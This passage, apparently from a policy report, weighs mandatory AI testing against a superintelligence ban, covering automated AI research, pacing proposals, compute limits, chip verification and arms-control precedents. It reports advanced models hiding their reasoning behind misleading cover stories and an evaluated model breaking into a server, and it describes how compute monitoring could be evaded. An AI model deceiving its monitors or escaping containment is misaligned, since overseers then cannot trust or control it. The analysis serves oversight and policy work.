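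Mills also reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". If so, OpenAI's new safeguards have a serious weakness, because they rely heavily on reading what models write.

### How far has self-improvement gone?

One of the most valuable internal uses of a model is research on its successor. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do all of this research. Suppose a company's model designs a second model, which designs a third, and the company releases only the third. A release test would examine the third model after the first two had designed their successors, perhaps with little human supervision.

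The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes three dangers. Models might gain new abilities to hack or design viruses before anyone has prepared defences. Models might improve faster than the methods for controlling them. A company might gain great power over everyone else by keeping much better models for itself. This last danger requires no malfunction, so a model could pass every safety test and still create it.

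The institute finds good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of the tasks by 2032.

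It is less clear that this has made AI progress faster. Anthropic's own measurements put its Mythos models on a higher trend line, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

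Part of the disagreement is about words, since Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists rather than replacing them. AI can also do much of the work without speeding up research dramatically. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 40 to write code, 40 to wait for experiments to run and 20 to decide what to try. If AI reduces the coding time to zero, the project still takes 60 days, so research is about 1.7 times as fast. If AI also makes the decisions instantly, the project takes 40 days and research is 2.5 times as fast. Going faster would then require more computing power or better-chosen experiments.

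AI could write nearly all of a company's code and still produce only a modest speed-up. The calculation is less reassuring about control, because in this example people have stopped making decisions by the time research is 2.5 times as fast.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the monitoring bill

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The number later passed 1,300. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

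The signatories turned to governments because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators behind three AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

"Pacing" can mean anything from a short delay to a long halt. The Institute for Progress proposes a narrower meaning. The government would specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and above what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences or products for customers. Progress could still be faster than it is today. The institute thinks the case for preparing is good, but finds that the arguments about how serious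 the risks are, and whether pacing is the right response, are mainly qualitative.

Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August as a direct response to the statement. Under the bill, CAISI would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own, and its pre-release tests would have to measure that ability. Federal evaluators could also request a company's internal figures, such as how much work its AI completes without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

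These figures would help settle the dispute about self-improvement, since outsiders now depend on what companies choose to publish. But the bill relies on voluntary testing agreements between the government and companies, and its sponsors describe a power to request information, not to stop anything. The bill would have given officials a better idea of what OpenAI's models could do in July, but would not have prevented the break-in.

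### What early harm does to the case for testing

The earlier comparison of a test gate with a ban assumed that no dangerous model does harm before it is tested. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that the test passes 95% of the safe ones and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. If one of the ten dangerous models now does its harm before the test, the test can't prevent it. The test misses 0.9 of the other nine on average, which makes 1.9 harmful models for about 940 safe ones. A ban is then better if a dangerous model does more than 940 ÷ 1.9, or about 495, times as much harm as a safe one does good.

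| Dangerous models that do harm before the gate | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% | Test catches 99% | Test catches all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 | 940 | 9,405 | No limit |
| One in ten | 171 | 495 | 863 | 940 |

Even a perfect test brings the limit back only to about 940. Raising the share of dangerous models caught from 90% to 99% used to make the limit ten times as high, but now it less than doubles it. A developer in this position would do better to spend money on containment than on better tests.

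The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the July incident does not provide a real one. That incident also caused far less harm than the disasters that supporters of a ban have in mind. The calculation still assumes a perfectly enforced ban.

### Earlier gates, inspectors, limits or a ban

The obvious remedy is to move the test earlier, to before internal use. Suppose that three of every ten early harms happen in training and testing, and seven in internal use. With the same 90% accuracy, the earlier test would raise the limit from 495 to about 740. The SAFE AI Act draft includes such a test, and so does California's AB 1, which would have the state assign the evaluators, according to Newsweek. But the July incident happened during an evaluation, so a test before internal use would have come too late.

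A required check during training would come sooner. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company concedes that it will be hard to make these documents as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. An official who had to approve the start of a run would know even less, since there would be no finished model to examine.

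Inspectors on site could watch the work as it happens. OpenAI allowed a limited version of this after the break-in, when two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked on its premises for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Each of the three would have had to read nearly 4,000 messages and files a day to cover all 70,000. Permanent inspectors would therefore need AI tools of their own, and they would also need the authority to stop a run. They could have noticed the warning signs in May, but they would be less useful against an attack that took minutes.

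Limits on pace would give the people responsible for safeguards more time. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants all developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. Regulators could write a perplexity figure into a rule, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a model can break into a server. The proposal also doesn't specify the first threshold.

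| Remedy | Early harm it could prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before or during training | Escapes from runs with poor containment | Officials have to judge abilities that the model does not have yet |
| Test before internal use | Harm from staff use and automated research | Does not cover training or the test itself |
| Inspectors on site | Harm that builds up over days or weeks | Too slow for a sudden attack |
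| Limits on pace | Abilities growing faster than safeguards | Needs a good measure and rivals who comply |
| Development ban | All harm from the prohibited systems | Gives up their benefits and has to be enforceable |

### What would each side accept as proof?

Companies that want to continue mainly try to prove that their safeguards work. In August, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as the measures described in the report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Supporters of a legal gate would want an independent check of such a report, and would probably accept a model if outside experts had tried hard to defeat its containment and failed.

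The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires scientific consensus, which is a much higher standard. The MIRI researchers would want to understand how a superintelligence works before anyone trained it, so a good record with today's models would not satisfy them either.

Supporters of testing can explain OpenAI's July incident as a correctable mistake, because the company had left off safeguards and missed warnings. The September incident is harder for them to explain because OpenAI had already strengthened its controls, although the agent did far less than in July and the company stopped the run. A serious break-in by a model with every safeguard in place would be much better evidence for a ban than either incident.

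A period without a serious escape during training would be weak evidence that one won't happen. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer that completed 50 independent training runs without one could still face a risk of about 6% in the next run. That might be tolerable if the worst outcome resembled the July break-in, but people who fear extinction would not accept it.

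## Can a ban be defined, verified and enforced across countries?

Both comparisons of a test gate with a ban assumed that governments could enforce the ban perfectly. In practice, governments would have to define which systems the ban covers, detect when someone builds one, and stop developers in countries that never agreed to it. They could probably enforce a limit on very large training runs for a few years if the United States and China both wanted to. Low limits on the size of training runs and bans on research are much harder to enforce.

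### Does the definition already cover released models?

Under the definition in the summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, AI need only "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That probably covers models already on sale. The leading models write code, translate and pass professional exams better than most people, and on the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* the five best models were right more often than people. A developer could reply that these models still make mistakes a child would not, or that "human performance" means an expert's. The summary doesn't specify which humans to compare against, how many domains make a broad range, or how reliable the system must be.

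Small changes in wording produce very different laws. The bill's later text, as Stan described it, covers only systems that beat humans in "most" domains, so someone would have to list and count the domains. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If a statute used "all", a system that could outwit every government but sometimes miscounted objects in a picture would be legal.

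The bill's other test, whether a system could disempower humanity, is closer to the actual danger, but nobody can safely run an experiment to prove that a system meets it. The summary's examples include "undermining the U.S. government", which might cover an effective propaganda tool. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on AI and legal personality, questions whether the law can easily define similarity to a human mind in computational terms.

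A limit on computation avoids these arguments, but someone has to choose the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four would make training illegal above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft to 10²⁷ in two others. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and their computation has grown about fivefold a year. The highest limit would therefore have allowed every model known in 2025, while the lowest would have prohibited many of them.

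The MIRI draft also forbids using more than 10²³ operations to improve an existing model. Without this rule, a developer could take a model that was legal when the treaty began and keep training it. The two proposals with the highest limits also restrict the speed of computation. At the lower of their two speed limits, 10¹⁹ operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years, giving other governments time to react.

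Governments could instead restrict particular kinds of research, as in the Institute for Progress's version of pacing. Such restrictions are more precise than a general limit, but they can depend on what researchers intend. For example, the institute says that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only if the aim is to make a model better aligned may be impossible to verify, even in principle. A method that makes a translation program cheaper to train may also make a superintelligence cheaper to train.

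### How many chips does a forbidden run need?

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip completes

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.26 × 10²² operations a year.

A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 7,900 chip-years, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10²⁴ needs 79 chip-years, or 1,000 chips for the same 29 days. (The earlier estimate that 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ in two years assumed that they did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At 40% use they would need about five years.)

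Each such chip needs roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the server. The last column below uses estimates from 2023 that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It counts data centres of all kinds, since an inspector can't tell in advance which ones do AI work.

| Limit on training | Chip-years | Chips for a 29-day run | Power | Data centres at least that large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Some of those in the next row |
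| 10²⁵ | 790 | 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 |
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 1,000 | 1 MW | About 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 10²³ | 7.9 | 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Lowering the limit from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations could add thousands of sites to the watch list. The list would be even longer if it included sites where a developer could evade the limit by training slowly, because 100 chips can reach 10²⁴ operations in about ten months. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity.

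Better algorithms also make any fixed limit on computation less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ operations today to train a system that can automate AI research. If that requirement falls 3-fold a year, a developer could train such a system within a limit of 10²⁴ operations after about four years. At 10-fold a year it would take two years, and at 60-fold just over one.

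Nobody knows the true rate of efficiency gains. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of 2-fold to 6-fold from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of about 10-fold, but its individual estimates run from 2-fold to 400-fold, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grew with model size. If that is right, the gains came largely from ever bigger training runs, and a ban on big runs would slow them too.

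The cost of running models also matters. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an Epoch AI analysis, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These prices are for using models and partly reflect competition between companies, so they don't show how fast training costs are falling.

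They do show why a ban would have to come before the dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, as Barnett points out. Suppose a prohibited model did useful research on 1,600 chips. If the number of chips needed fell as fast as Roodman and Bye's prices, fewer than ten would be enough two years later, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 unmonitored. Governments could not rely on deleting the model afterwards, because the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to another that it had destroyed every copy.

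### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. By the calculation above, a million chips in one place could complete 10²⁷ operations in a month. That is an upper bound on secret computing, because a site using as much electricity as a large city would be hard to hide.

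Smaller sites are a more realistic worry. A site with 10,000 chips usually has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building, but at 1,000 chips the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government disguised it. Ten thousand chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten months, so a high limit doesn't solve the problem.

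Once inspectors find a site, they have to determine what its chips are doing. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a visitor to a data centre would find no physical trace to tell a permitted computation from a prohibited one. A single visit is therefore of little use, and inspectors need instruments that record continuously.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested one such instrument, a probe that measures the electric current going into a chip. A detector learned the pattern of permitted work from an initial recording, then flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of undeclared training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in several ways. But if an operator corrupted the initial recording, the detector could miss hidden training and give no sign that it was failing.

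The test used one chip and a very small model. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had a detector with that error rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of detectors at once, but nobody has yet shown that this works in a full data centre.

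Devices built into the chips could count operations directly or prevent the chips from running without a licence. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and concluded that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If efficiency improved 10-fold each year, the computation needed for a given ability would fall at least 100,000-fold in that time.

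| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | Who owns chips, and where they are | Feasible in under a year | People who don't register |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 MW | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| Power monitoring | Undeclared training on known chips | Tested on single chips | False alarms; a corrupted baseline |
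| Network monitoring | Records of data entering and leaving a cluster | Under research | Undeclared chips |
| Controls inside chips | How much computation a chip has done | Several years away | Tampering; chips already sold |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and forbidden research | Available now | Somebody has to talk |

The register estimate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which suggests requiring any data centre that uses more than a megawatt to register. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a form of network monitoring, but relies entirely on other methods to find undeclared chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, by optimistic measures. It recommends a joint government-industry programme, with prizes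 for teams that cheat on mock agreements without getting caught.

Until better verification tools exist, governments can switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that they stay off. This crude method would be reliable at known sites, but it would also end the permitted uses of AI that make a treaty tolerable to its members.

### Policing ideas

The MIRI draft's research limits are the hardest to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had devised about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, so a researcher could do similar work without exceeding the treaty's 16-chip limit. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them properly takes far more chips.

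Scher lists 28 ways to enforce research limits, including interviews, undercover operations, resident auditors, AI systems that search a company's code for signs of forbidden work, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could add asylum for the whistleblower's family. Scher also considers lie detectors, but American scientists have never established that they work as a screening tool.

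Such a ban could be useful without catching everyone. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can push frontier AI forward, and most would obey the law or lose their funding. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the four years it took to get under the 10²⁴ limit in the earlier example would become at least 40. The guess assumes that people do the research. This kind of enforcement would get much weaker once research is automated, because an AI system that can do the work needs no salary, cannot be tempted by a reward, and can be copied onto any suitable computer.

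### Would other countries carry on?

The most common objection to a ban is that China would continue developing AI. China's government signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned of "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither statement called for a halt, and Beijing treats AI as a major source of economic growth. Chinese companies joined American ones in signing voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that the US and Chinese governments discuss verification methods at their dialogue that September, a much more limited step than negotiating a ban.

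A country that stopped alone would not stay ahead for long. The institute estimated in August that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, about three months behind the best public closed one. The measures differ, but both gaps are far shorter than the decades of safety research that MIRI thinks may be necessary. A domestic ban would also do nothing about foreign weights that Americans had already downloaded.

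The United States could try to lengthen its lead over China. American and allied factories produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, according to the institute, but American developers have access to only about ten times as much as their Chinese rivals. Chinese developers narrow the gap through approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for front companies, and rented cloud computing. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chinese companies also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Stopping this would add about seven months to the lead, according to one industry estimate. The institute thinks the lead might exceed two years with every measure in place.

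A longer U.S. lead could allow more time for negotiations, but Chinese officials could not easily tell whether the United States intended to use it to pause or to win. Tighter export controls may make them less willing to sign a treaty, but may also give Washington something to offer in exchange.

Supporters of a ban answer that nobody can win the race. If nobody can control a superintelligence, one built in either the United States or China threatens both governments equally. Scher and colleagues think both governments would act once their leaders understood the danger. But this depends on leaders believing that a superintelligence can't be controlled. A government that expects to control it will see an enormous military advantage, and may suspect that its rival's warnings are a trick.

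The supporters' more practical answer is that few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory those processors need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could inspect or halt these few factories. If the United States and China agreed, they could probably prevent most other countries from building a large cluster. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that prohibitions may push a technology underground or offshore, but a developer who moved abroad would still need the chips.

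Controlling chip factories has less effect on the 20 million chips already in use, and it helps only while production stays concentrated. Barnett sorts the developments that could defeat a ban by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could change their minds about inspections or strengthen weak penalties, but they could hardly make researchers forget a more efficient method or recall a dangerous model after its release. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they never impose a ban. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early for the same reason.

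### What made earlier bans hold

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapon but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, after the United States objected that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. A ban on AI research poses a similar verification problem, because a forbidden experiment can look like a legal one.

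Nuclear test bans have done better, largely because explosions are hard to hide. The 1963 treaty prohibited tests in the air, in space and under water, where the United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's tests from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. By then the US government had started Project Vela to improve detection, and the Institute for Progress offers that project as a model for research on AI verification. A 1996 treaty extended the ban to underground tests, but it has never formally taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025, and a network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six of its tests.

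A training run on 100,000 chips is somewhat like a nuclear test in the atmosphere, because other countries can see the site. But they would need access to find out what the chips are computing. Arms control offers precedents for such access. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, though Scher notes that no member has ever done so.

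In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the risks. Researchers generally complied. The pause worked partly because it was short and because the field was small and depended on public grants. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to replace most of the pause with containment rules matched to the danger of each experiment. This is a good precedent for a moratorium that ends in a system of safety rules, but companies had not yet invested hundreds of billions of dollars in recombinant DNA, as they have in AI.

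Bans on cloning humans have also held so far. Dozens of countries prohibit it, although the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is non-binding, and no birth of a cloned child has been confirmed. Few people want to clone themselves, the procedure would endanger the child, and a country that refuses to do it loses no wealth or military power. The temptation to build powerful AI is much greater. A related taboo failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

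Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, by contrast, countries gave up commercially valuable chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty controls. Manufacturers had substitutes to sell, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China, where production then fell.

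A treaty on superintelligence could copy the trade restrictions and the payments. It could also offer a partial substitute, because the MIRI draft allows people to keep using existing models and to build specialised ones for uses such as self-driving cars. This substitute would satisfy a hospital more easily than a company whose investors expect it to build a superintelligence. Scientists also could not detect a violation by sampling the air.

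### Which problems would a testing law share?

Mandatory testing also has to define which models it covers, and a compute threshold would become outdated just as a ban's limit would. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. A company could understate its figure, or split a training run among several providers so that none of them saw the total.

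Barnett argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. This is true if a government wants to be nearly certain that nobody trains a powerful model without approval. A government that only wants to test commercial products needs much less monitoring. A company has to show a model to customers to sell it, so the regulator can find it without satellite monitoring. Domestic enforcement can also rely on lawsuits, fines and whistleblowers, and the Institute for Progress thinks such enforcement may be feasible without new technology. Tests before internal use would be harder to enforce, because developers might want to hide their models from inspectors.

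Foreign competition is a bigger problem for a ban than for a review before release. A review mainly delays a developer's sales, while a ban gives foreign rivals an advantage that grows for as long as they keep developing AI. Each year, countries that join a ban therefore have more reason to cheat and to suspect one another of cheating.

Mandatory testing can also remain useful despite more evasion than a ban can. If a testing law covers nine of ten frontier developers, the public still gets most of the law's protection against ordinary faults and misuse. A ban that stops nine of ten also reduces the danger and may delay it by years, but it fails at its main purpose if the tenth developer builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.
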